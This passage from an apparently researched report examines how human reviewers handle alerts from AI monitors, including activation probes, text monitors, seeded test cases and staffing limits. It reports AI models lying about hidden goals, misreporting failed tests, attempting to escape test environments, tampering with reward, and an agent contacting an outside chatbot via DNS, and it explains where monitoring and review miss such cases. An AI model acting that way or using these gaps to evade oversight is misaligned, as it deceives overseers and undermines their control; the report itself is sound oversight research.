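Passi and Singh also argue that agents which usually work correctly can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Their fieldwork doesn't measure this, but the low-prevalence effect would predict it. They studied people who use and test agents, and they report no miss rates, so their evidence is better for explaining why review is difficult than for estimating how often it fails.

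They advise organisations to give overseers time, training and relevant expertise, and to decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to repeat the work. Making review part of someone's job isn't enough by itself, since the staff who reviewed Anthropic's training environments still wrongly dismissed some flags.

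## Can a reviewer check an alert about a model's internal state?

A drug alert names two drugs, so a prescriber who doubts it can look up the interaction and read the patient's chart. A probe's alert gives only a score, such as 0.97, which the reviewer can't look up. But the reviewer can read the transcript, and this is often enough to check the alert. For example, if a probe flags a request for malicious code, the reviewer can find the request in the transcript.

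However, a text monitor would probably have caught that request too. A probe adds the most when the text looks harmless, but a reviewer who reads that text will find nothing wrong and dismiss the alert. As a probe gets better at finding what text monitors miss, more of its true alerts will therefore look false to reviewers.

No published study appears to have measured how people respond to alerts from activation monitors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on human oversight of AI in general as conceptual or limited mostly to artificial tasks. The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking AI-written text and of clinicians using diagnostic software.

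### The same denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an alert that a reviewer can't check by reading the transcript. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so only its denial was a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. An activation probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

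If one such denial in 100 were a lie, those rates would give a PPV of 24%. That is respectable by the standards of sepsis alerts, but a reviewer with only the transcripts could not tell which alerts were true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a lie an introspective falsehood if recognising it requires knowing what the model believes. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, as when an agent says a test passed after the test software reported a failure. A reviewer can confirm an alert about a contextual falsehood by checking the earlier part of the transcript.

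We don't know what share of a working probe's true alerts reviewers would be unable to confirm by reading, but it may be small. On a benchmark in which agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the sabotage must usually have been visible in the actions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes the related point that a detector of factual errors that reads activations can score well by itself and still add little to what the model's output already reveals. A developer should therefore count the true cases that only the probe catches, since reviewers will have the most trouble with those.

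A reviewer can also dismiss a true alert because the model's written reasoning seems plausible. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examined 120 cases in which a nudge in the prompt had changed a model's answer. A text monitor and a human each read the model's reasoning and judged whether the nudge had influenced it. They disagreed in 14 cases, and in 10 of those the monitor recognised the influence and the human didn't. In most of the disagreements, the reasoning mentioned the nudge and then rejected it, and the human accepted this as a decision on the merits. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the paper calls them ambiguous, but the nudge had changed the answer in all of them.

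### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

The nearest real case is the one at Anthropic, where some reviewers dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives and the flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic doesn't say that the monitors read activations, so the case is evidence about flags in general. The reviewers made this mistake even though such flags are easier to check than a flag about a hidden goal. A reviewer who doubts that a model can cheat in an environment can try to cheat in it, or look for past runs in which a model did.

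Such mistakes may have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company suspects that gaps in its quality control contributed to the real incidents of 2026, though it has not traced any of them to a wrongly dismissed flag. It later said it had renewed its efforts to remove environments that allow cheating, and that monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance.

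Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the new, tighter criteria for dismissing a flag. For a probe's alert, a sensible rule would be that reviewers can't dismiss it just because they find nothing wrong in the transcript. They would have to identify a harmless cause, such as a security course that uses real attack code, or mark the alert "unresolved". The developer would then need a plan for unresolved alerts, perhaps closer monitoring of the same agent, or they would pile up.

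### When a wrong dismissal becomes a training label

Developers have good reason to retrain probes on reviewers' verdicts, because a few dozen examples from the target setting improved the probe that McKenzie and colleagues built. But a few dozen wrong verdicts can probably damage a probe.

Suppose a probe produces 100 alerts, of which 20 are true, and reviewers dismiss all 80 false alerts but also 10 of the true ones.

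| | Confirmed | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Reviewers confirm 10 of 100 alerts, so the developer calculates a PPV of 10%, when the actual figure is 20%. If the developer retrains the probe on the reviewers' verdicts, ten harmful cases go into the training data labeled as harmless.

How much damage this does depends on which cases the reviewers missed. A probe trained on verdicts learns to predict what reviewers will confirm, not what is true. If reviewers never confirm a false alert, then for any kind of case

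P(confirmed) = P(true) × P(confirmed, if true)

If reviewers miss half the true cases of every kind, a probe retrained on their labels will halve all its probabilities. The ranking of cases stays the same, and the developer can compensate by lowering the threshold. But reviewers are more likely to miss the cases that look harmless. Suppose 50 alerts have suspicious text and 50 have innocent text, with ten true alerts in each group. If reviewers confirm all ten in the suspicious group and none in the other, the retrained probe learns that cases with innocent text are never harmful and stops flagging them.

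| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 50 |
| True alerts | 20 | 10 |
| Alerts confirmed | 10 | 10 |
| Measured PPV | 10% | 20% |
| Actual PPV | 20% | 20% |

The retrained probe catches half as many harmful cases, and the ones it now misses are those that justified reading activations. The developer's figures still show an improvement, because reviewers have half the work and the measured PPV has doubled. The effect would rarely be this clean in real retraining, because the probe would keep its original training examples and the two groups' activations would overlap, but the error would push in the same direction.

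The training data behind *Telling FIBS* suggests a way around this. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts in which the text, or in some cases common knowledge, showed whether the model was lying. They estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, compared with 10% in the example. Probes trained on this data also caught introspective lies. A developer could train on cases that someone can verify, leave out alerts that reviewers dismissed only because the text looked innocent, and rely on the probe to generalise.

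That works only if both kinds of lie leave a similar trace. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the extreme example of a system that looks up stored answers, where nothing in the store would distinguish a new lie from an honest reply. Language models evidently differ from that system in the cases Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, but a developer can't assume they do for every kind of deception.

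### Highlighted text and similar cases

A reviewer would find a score easier to check if the alert showed which parts of the text produced it. For a linear probe that averages over tokens, the software can calculate exactly how much each token raised the score and highlight the passages that raised it most.

Highlights can help when the problem is in the passage itself. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI-written answers, some containing planted errors, and quizzed them on the facts. Participants could open the source documents. A text monitor flagged suspect sentences, and the researchers varied how much of the monitor's output participants saw.

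| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences highlighted | 84.4% |
| Highlights coloured by type of error | 87.5% |
| Coloured highlights with written explanations | 86.9% |

The explanations brought no measurable gain, but participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which display works. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers deliberately mislabelled sentences, and accuracy was lower.

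When a monitor reads activations, the token it highlights may mean nothing to a reviewer, because a token's activations also carry information about the text before it. Tillman and Mossing cite research in which models gathered information about a passage's sentiment at its punctuation marks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 writing a couplet and found its plan to rhyme with "rabbit" at the line break before the second line, where a highlight would be of little use to a reviewer.

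The agent monitor in *Telling FIBS* would be even harder to illustrate. After each of the agent's steps, the software inserts a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for, and supplies the answer itself. The probe compares the activations for "Yes" and "No" in this inserted exchange, so highlighting would point to words that the researchers wrote.

The software could also show past alerts with similar activations and how they turned out. If seven of the 20 most similar alerts proved true, the reviewer would have a better estimate for this kind of case than the overall PPV. But that estimate depends on the past verdicts being correct. In the retraining example, the ten harmful cases with innocent text would appear as false alarms, which would encourage reviewers to dismiss similar cases.

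### What a second monitor can add

Probes and text monitors tend to make different mistakes, so a text monitor can offer a useful second opinion on a probe's alert. But when the text looks harmless, the monitor's "no concern" result can mislead, because the reviewer sees the same result whether or not the monitor was likely to catch the problem. Suppose an alert has a 20% chance of being true, and the text monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. If the monitor catches 90% of true cases of this kind, a "no concern" result lowers the chance to about 2.5%. If the text reveals so little that the monitor would catch only 5% of them, the same result lowers it only to about 19%.

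For alerts like these, a second probe trained on different data would be more informative than another reader of the same text, provided the two probes don't make the same errors.

A reviewer should probably see the log entry that the second monitor flagged before seeing its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant on cases where the AI was unsure. When they saw only the evidence it had found, their accuracy was 79.3% on cases the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On cases it judged wrongly, their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy without help. Showing people the AI's judgment made them rely on it too much.

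Specific tests seem to be particularly useful evidence. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 graduate students judged whether updates to AI agents had preserved the agents' earlier behaviour. Seeing the results of tests for particular behaviours made the students less likely both to wrongly accept an update and to wrongly reject one. The gap between their confidence and accuracy also narrowed, from 19 percentage points to 8.

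Giving people more to read is less promising. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reading an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. A reviewer's confidence that an alert is false is therefore weak evidence that it is false.

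### Descriptions written from activations

The natural language autoencoder, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is a more direct way to explain a score. One model writes a short description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The versions for three Claude models recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

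That objective does not require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model believed, which are the ones a reviewer would want.

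Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a flaw in the criterion itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what that activation does. They worry that a regulator might treat such descriptions as testimony and their absence as proof of innocence.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives that worry some support. In its experiment, automated readers had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the others had one or two details changed. A score of 0% meant the reader did no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another. With the transcripts,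 it scored 92% to 100%. Human readers might do better or worse, but reviewers should clearly get facts about the conversation from the transcript.

Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which a reader couldn't tell from the transcript. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. A reviewer who received a correct alert from that probe would have found no support for it in the description and might well have dismissed it.

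Descriptions of a model's activations are more useful as leads. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it. In those cases, some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". A reviewer who read that phrase could check whether the records existed, rather than try to check the model's internal state.

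Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training that penalised them. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Neither the penalty nor their other changes clearly made the descriptions better at revealing whether a hint had caused a wrong answer.

Compute is less of an obstacle for review than for screening. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A cascade could generate descriptions only around the tokens the probe flagged.

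### Explanations did not rescue clinicians from a biased model

In a randomised study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard AI model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half of them also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

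| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations made little difference to the harm from the biased model, and that difference could have been due to chance. But the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations openly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

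Explanations add little to good predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Another approach is to withhold the software's predictions when they are uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, again on cases of respiratory failure. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition the patient has. A monitor that withheld uncertain alerts could create the same problem.

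These clinicians mostly erred by trusting a wrong model, so the studies can't show whether explanations would stop reviewers from dismissing correct alerts, which is the danger with a probe. They do give reason to doubt that highlighting alone would help reviewers tell true alerts from false ones, especially since the clinicians could examine the X-ray themselves.

### Changing the input and running the model again

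Reviewers can check some alerts about internal states if they can test the model as well as read its output. Studies by Denamganaï, Bazzani and Mossing established whether a hint had influenced an answer by removing the hint and asking again. Hollinsworth and colleagues use similar reasoning in one of their tests of belief. If a model denies something under pressure but affirms it once the pressure is gone, they count the denial as a knowing falsehood. Anthropic is rerunning its models with targeted changes to their environment as part of its investigation into the 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

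A reviewer could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose a probe flags an agent for deceiving its user about a failed test, and the reviewer suspects that a bonus for finishing on time is the cause. The reviewer could run the task ten times with the bonus and ten times without. If the agent misreports the result nine times with the bonus and once without, the reviewer has evidence for that suspicion that rereading the transcript could not provide.

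This check requires a safe copy of the agent's environment and a guess about what to change. It would not have exposed the hidden goal in *Telling FIBS* if the model denied having the goal in every version of the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues knew which denial was a lie only because they knew how each model had been trained, so a reviewer of such an alert would need access to the training records or to someone who can consult them.

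## How much oversight results, and how to measure it

A bad session can get past an oversight system at five points. The monitors may never read it, or may read it without flagging it. A reviewer may open the alert too late, or mistake it for a false alarm. Finally, staff may do nothing about a case that the reviewer has confirmed. The share of bad sessions that people stop is therefore a product:

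real oversight = share of activity monitored × sensitivity of the monitors × share of alerts opened in time × share of true alerts recognised × share of recognised cases acted on

Because the five shares are multiplied together, people stop only 59% of bad sessions even if each share is 90%. One very low share can also keep the result low, however high the others are. For example, while Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for its outside contractors, the quality of its reviewers made no difference to that traffic. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors during that time.

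### From ten bad sessions to the ones people stop

In the running example, the monitors check all million sessions. The probe and the text monitor together pass on 81% of the bad ones, so about 8 of the 10 reach a reviewer each day. If the reviewer opens every alert in time and staff act on every confirmed case, the number of bad sessions they act on depends on how many true alerts the reviewer recognises.

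| Share of true alerts recognised | Bad sessions caught, out of 10 | Real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | about 1 | 11% |
| 50% | about 4 | 41% |
| 90% | about 7 | 73% |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in the Claude Code experiment. Those testers were users interrupted during a coding task, so the figure only illustrates the effect of very poor review and isn't an estimate for trained reviewers.

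Judging by the table, a developer would also probably gain more from helping reviewers recognise true alerts than from improving the monitors. If reviewers recognise half of the true alerts, perfect monitors would raise the daily catch from about four to five. Raising recognition to 75% with the existing monitors would raise it to about six.

The last share in the product, the fraction of recognised bad sessions that staff act on, gets little attention. Doctors in Leuven accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, and at that rate staff would act on about three of the four bad sessions that a reviewer recognised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that the company had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. The company expected them to catch blatant misconduct but perhaps not subtler kinds that leave no clear proof.

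Each share has to be measured on the bad sessions that reached that step, because those may differ from the average. A company that monitors 90% of its activity covers far less than 90% of the bad sessions if most of them occur in the other 10%.

Improving one share can also lower the next. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined face recognition, where software proposes that two photographs show the same person and a human checks the match. The share of wrong matches that reviewers caught fell by more than half at the strictest threshold, which lets through about one non-matching pair in 100,000. Presumably the remaining wrong matches were between people who look very alike.

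Wrong matches correspond to false alerts, but true alerts could follow the same pattern. Suppose a reviewer sees 8.1 bad sessions a day and recognises 50% of them, and a better probe then raises the number they see to 9.5. If the extra sessions look innocent and the reviewer recognises only 10% of them, the reviewer will catch about 4.2 bad sessions a day, up from 4.05. A developer who assumed that recognition would stay at 50% would have expected 4.75.

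### Reviewer-hours

Earlier examples assumed that a reviewer handles 50 alerts a day, which allows about ten minutes for each. A long record of an agent's work may take longer to review. At 30 minutes per alert, the 18 sorted alerts would take 9 reviewer-hours a day, slightly more than one full-time job, and the probe's 1,009 unsorted alerts would take about 500 reviewer-hours a day. The four-level scheme produces 226 cases a week, so it would need nearly three full-time reviewers instead of one.

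Staffing determines how many alerts people open. In eight hours, one person could open 16 of the 18 sorted alerts, including about seven of the eight true ones. If the same person opened 16 of the 1,009 unsorted alerts at random, they would find a true one about once a week.

Real pipelines produce far more flags than that. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Reading all 100,000 at 30 minutes each would take 1,250 people working 40-hour weeks.

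A serious incident could also produce many flags at once. If it produced 5,000, reviewers working at 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers would probably work faster in an emergency, but doubt that they would be fast enough.

Sending people more alerts can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because routine approvals use up the attention that the dangerous action needed. In the paper's demonstration with AI agents, safety was highest when the system escalated only some actions. The right number depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which a developer would have to measure.

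A small loss of attention is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the developer in the example adds 100 lower-scoring alerts a day, and one in 200 of them is true. The number of true alerts rises from 8.1 to 8.6 a day. If the longer queue lowers the share of true alerts that the reviewer recognizes from 50% to below 47%, the reviewer catches fewer bad sessions than before.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study that supports escalating only selected cases to people. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of true cases detected was about 15% higher with this approach than when people oversaw everything.

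### Why the override rate misleads

The share of alerts that reviewers dismiss is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't appear in the product. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 alerts, 45 of which are true.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 60 | 60 |
| True alerts confirmed | 40 | 18 |
| True alerts dismissed | 5 | 27 |
| Share of true alerts recognised | 89% | 40% |

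Both reviewers override 60% of alerts, but one recognises more than twice as many true alerts as the other. The override rate can also fall without any change in reviewers' skill or effort, for example when a filter removes false alerts.

Hospital studies show that the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. In the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, override rates were above 50% throughout, but the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies assessed patient outcomes.

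Research on alert fatigue has the same gap. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, 12 reported the number of alerts and 10 the override rate, but only 3 reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues also describe a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so a hospital that used override rates to decide which alerts to fix first would have chosen the wrong ones.

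Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, but this measure is still hypothetical. To validate it, researchers would have to check whether such falls occur when alerts become more numerous or less relevant, and whether the falls are accompanied by overload, desensitisation or distrust.

A reviewer responds appropriately to an AI monitor's alert by confirming it if it is true or dismissing it if it is false. The developer can therefore use this measure only if it knows which alerts are true, and in ordinary work it often doesn't.

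### A measurement plan

The plan below has at least one measurement for each share in the product. The airport evidence supports using seeded cases, but applying it to AI review is an inference.

| Share in the product | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Activity monitored | Records of which traffic the monitors read, and random review of unflagged sessions |
| Sensitivity of the monitors | Seeded cases placed at the start of the pipeline |
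| Alerts opened in time | Time from the model's action to the flag, and from the flag to the review |
| True alerts recognised | Seeded cases placed in the review queue, and blind re-review of dismissed alerts |
| Recognised cases acted on | Time from the reviewer's verdict to the response, and a count of confirmed cases with no response |

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a known true case that the developer places in the review stream to test whether reviewers catch it. Other fields already depend on such tests. US clinical laboratories, for example, face sanctions if they don't process test samples alongside those of real patients. The correct results are known but withheld from the laboratories.

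Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review AI agents' activity. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent records to test the automatic monitors in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but it has not tested the people who review what such monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

The best evidence on seeded cases comes from airports. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who caught more fake threats were also more likely to catch the real items that testers carried through. By the study's estimate, a screener one standard deviation better than average at spotting fake threats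 would catch about 85% of the real items, versus 79% for screeners overall.

The scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will catch. Screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so someone who catches 90% of the fakes will probably catch less than 90% of real ones. One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) found that screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

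Seeded AI cases could have the same fault if a language model writes them all in one style. Anthropic avoided this in a small test of its text monitor by hand-editing five real records of agents' work. Past incidents could supply more cases.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded cases. At the airport, the average detection rate for fake threats rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or perhaps because they had seen the same images too often. When nearly everyone scores well, it takes more cases to tell a strong screener from a weak one, so the number each screener needed in a half-year rose from 93 to 189. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more as the average detection rate approaches 90%, starting with the easiest images.

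Those numbers come from a measure called reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. Buser and colleagues found that reliability grew with the number of cases as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability with the current number of cases, and k is the number of cases in the new test divided by the current number. About 100 cases per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. By the formula, 200 cases would give about 0.82 and 400 about 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

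A human reviewer who gets one seeded case each working day would need about five months to reach 100. Until then, the developer can pool the whole team's results. If a team catches 80 of 100 seeded cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. To find the sustained fall that Ray and colleagues propose looking for, the developer would compare two periods. With 100 cases in each, a fall of less than about 11 points in the share caught could easily be due to chance.

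Seeding also changes the performance it measures. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer of the objects in an image when targets are rare. Seeding makes targets more common, which should help reviewers catch real ones too. But this benefit may disappear if the developer stops seeding, so the developer shouldn't assume that the detection rate measured during seeding still holds.

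The developer should place some seeded cases at the start of the pipeline and others directly in the review queue. Suppose 100 cases are placed at the start, the monitors flag 81, and the reviewers confirm 40 of those. The monitors missed 19 cases and the reviewers missed 41, so the developer should improve the review first. Cases placed directly in the queue test reviewers on attacks that the monitors would rarely flag.

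The set should also include cases the developer knows to be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by confirming every case. The airport's system tested only whether screeners caught fake threats, so it could not properly measure their false alarms.

For an activation monitor, some of the true cases should have text that looks harmless, because reviewers are most likely to dismiss those. To know which denials are lies, the developer could generate these cases with a model trained to have a hidden goal, like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues used. Reviewers who see only the transcript should do no better than chance on these cases. If they do better when the alert includes similar past cases or the results of a rerun, the extra evidence helps.

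Reviewers must learn that a case was seeded before anyone suspends a real user because of it. But Buser and colleagues warn that when software immediately tells a baggage screener that a bag contains no fake threat, the screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. People reviewing monitor alerts might similarly relax when told that an alert is not a test, so the system should automatically cancel the response to a seeded case and give reviewers their scores later.

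### Dismissed alerts and unflagged sessions

Seeded cases test only for the kinds of harm the developer has thought of. To find other mistakes, a second reviewer can recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, mixed with confirmed ones so that the reviewer doesn't know the first verdicts. This is one way to find mistakes like those made by reviewers at Anthropic who wrongly dismissed flags on training environments.

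In the running example, a reviewer who recognises half of the true alerts and judges the harmless ones correctly dismisses about 14 alerts a day, four of them true. A colleague who rechecks five of the 14 each day, and also recognises half of the true alerts, would find about 14 wrong dismissals in 20 working days. At 30 minutes each, the rechecks would take two and a half hours a day, plus the time for the confirmed alerts mixed in.

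The result is a minimum because it leaves out true alerts that both reviewers dismiss. The developer should correct the wrong dismissals before using any verdicts to retrain the probe.

Reviewers should also read some sessions that no monitor flagged, although bad sessions are too rare for a random sample to measure the monitors' sensitivity. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10 in a million unflagged sessions are bad, the developer would need reviewers to read about 300,000 of them and find nothing wrong, which would take 150,000 hours.

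A random sample can still reveal a large failure, such as a product whose traffic never reaches the monitors. Reviewers will probably find more if they read extra sessions from just below the probe's threshold and from traffic with little monitoring. The developer can then weight each group's results by its share of all sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that groups with few labelled cases give very uncertain rates.

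### Time to action

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident they describe, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review had begun, so a company that recorded only how soon people opened its alerts would have missed most of it.

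How quickly people need to act depends on the harm. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. A week may be soon enough to notice a bad tendency in a model and correct it in training, but it is far too late to stop an agent attacking another company's systems. The developer should therefore set a deadline for each kind of alert, and count an alert as opened in time only if the reviewer could still have prevented the harm.

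The developer should also watch for sudden increases in the delay. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could treat a surge of flags that lengthens the delay as a warning sign that a company's reviewers can't keep up.

### Results by alert type and reviewer

An average detection rate can hide a failure on the most serious alerts. Reviewers who catch 86 of 95 seeded password thefts but only one of five seeded sabotage attempts have an overall detection rate of 87%. Testing with only a few seeded alerts can also make reviewers look better than they are. A team that catches all ten of its seeded sabotage attempts could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%.

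To compare reviewers fairly, the developer should give them cases of similar difficulty, and each should judge about 100 cases before the developer draws even a preliminary conclusion. The developer should also repeat the tests whenever it changes a monitor. In the face recognition study, reviewers' false positive rates varied nearly twofold across four commercial algorithms, so a reviewer's score with one monitor may not hold for the next.

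Outside assessors could check many of these results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they examine which flags go to reviewers, how quickly the reviews happen and how many flags a filter discards before anyone sees them. It also warns that the findings may soon be out of date, because companies keep changing their monitoring.

### Results that would favour each view

With seeded cases in place, a developer could test the three views by assigning reviewers at random to different queues.

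| View | What to change | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop attending when alerts are many | Halve the number of alerts and keep the PPV the same | Reviewers recognise a larger share of the seeded cases | The share stays the same |
| Most overrides are correct answers to bad alerts | Raise the PPV and keep the number of alerts the same | Reviewers recognise a larger share, and re-review upholds nearly all dismissals | The share stays the same, or re-review reverses many dismissals |
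| Machines should sort alerts first | Add a text monitor and keep the reviewer-hours the same | People stop more of the cases seeded at the start of the pipeline | The text monitor loses more cases than the reviewers gain |

The fatigue view also predicts a decline over time. It would gain support if reviewers with long queues fell further below their own baselines, month after month, than reviewers with short queues.

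These trials would need about 170 seeded cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recognition from 50% to 65%. Five reviewers who each got one seeded case per workday would take about seven weeks to complete one group.

Testing reviewers at a very low PPV is harder, because every seeded case is a true alert and raises the PPV. For a reviewer who opens 50 of the probe's alerts a day, one seeded case a day would raise it from 0.9% to nearly 3%. To keep the PPV close to its normal level, the developer would have to seed cases rarely, and would therefore need many reviewers or a much longer trial.

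The tests could support more than one view, since reviewers may respond both to the number of alerts and to how many are true. If neither change made a difference, the reviewers might lack the knowledge to judge the cases, or the alerts might not give them enough evidence. The developer could then test whether specialists recognise more of the same seeded cases, or whether reviewers do better when they can rerun the model.
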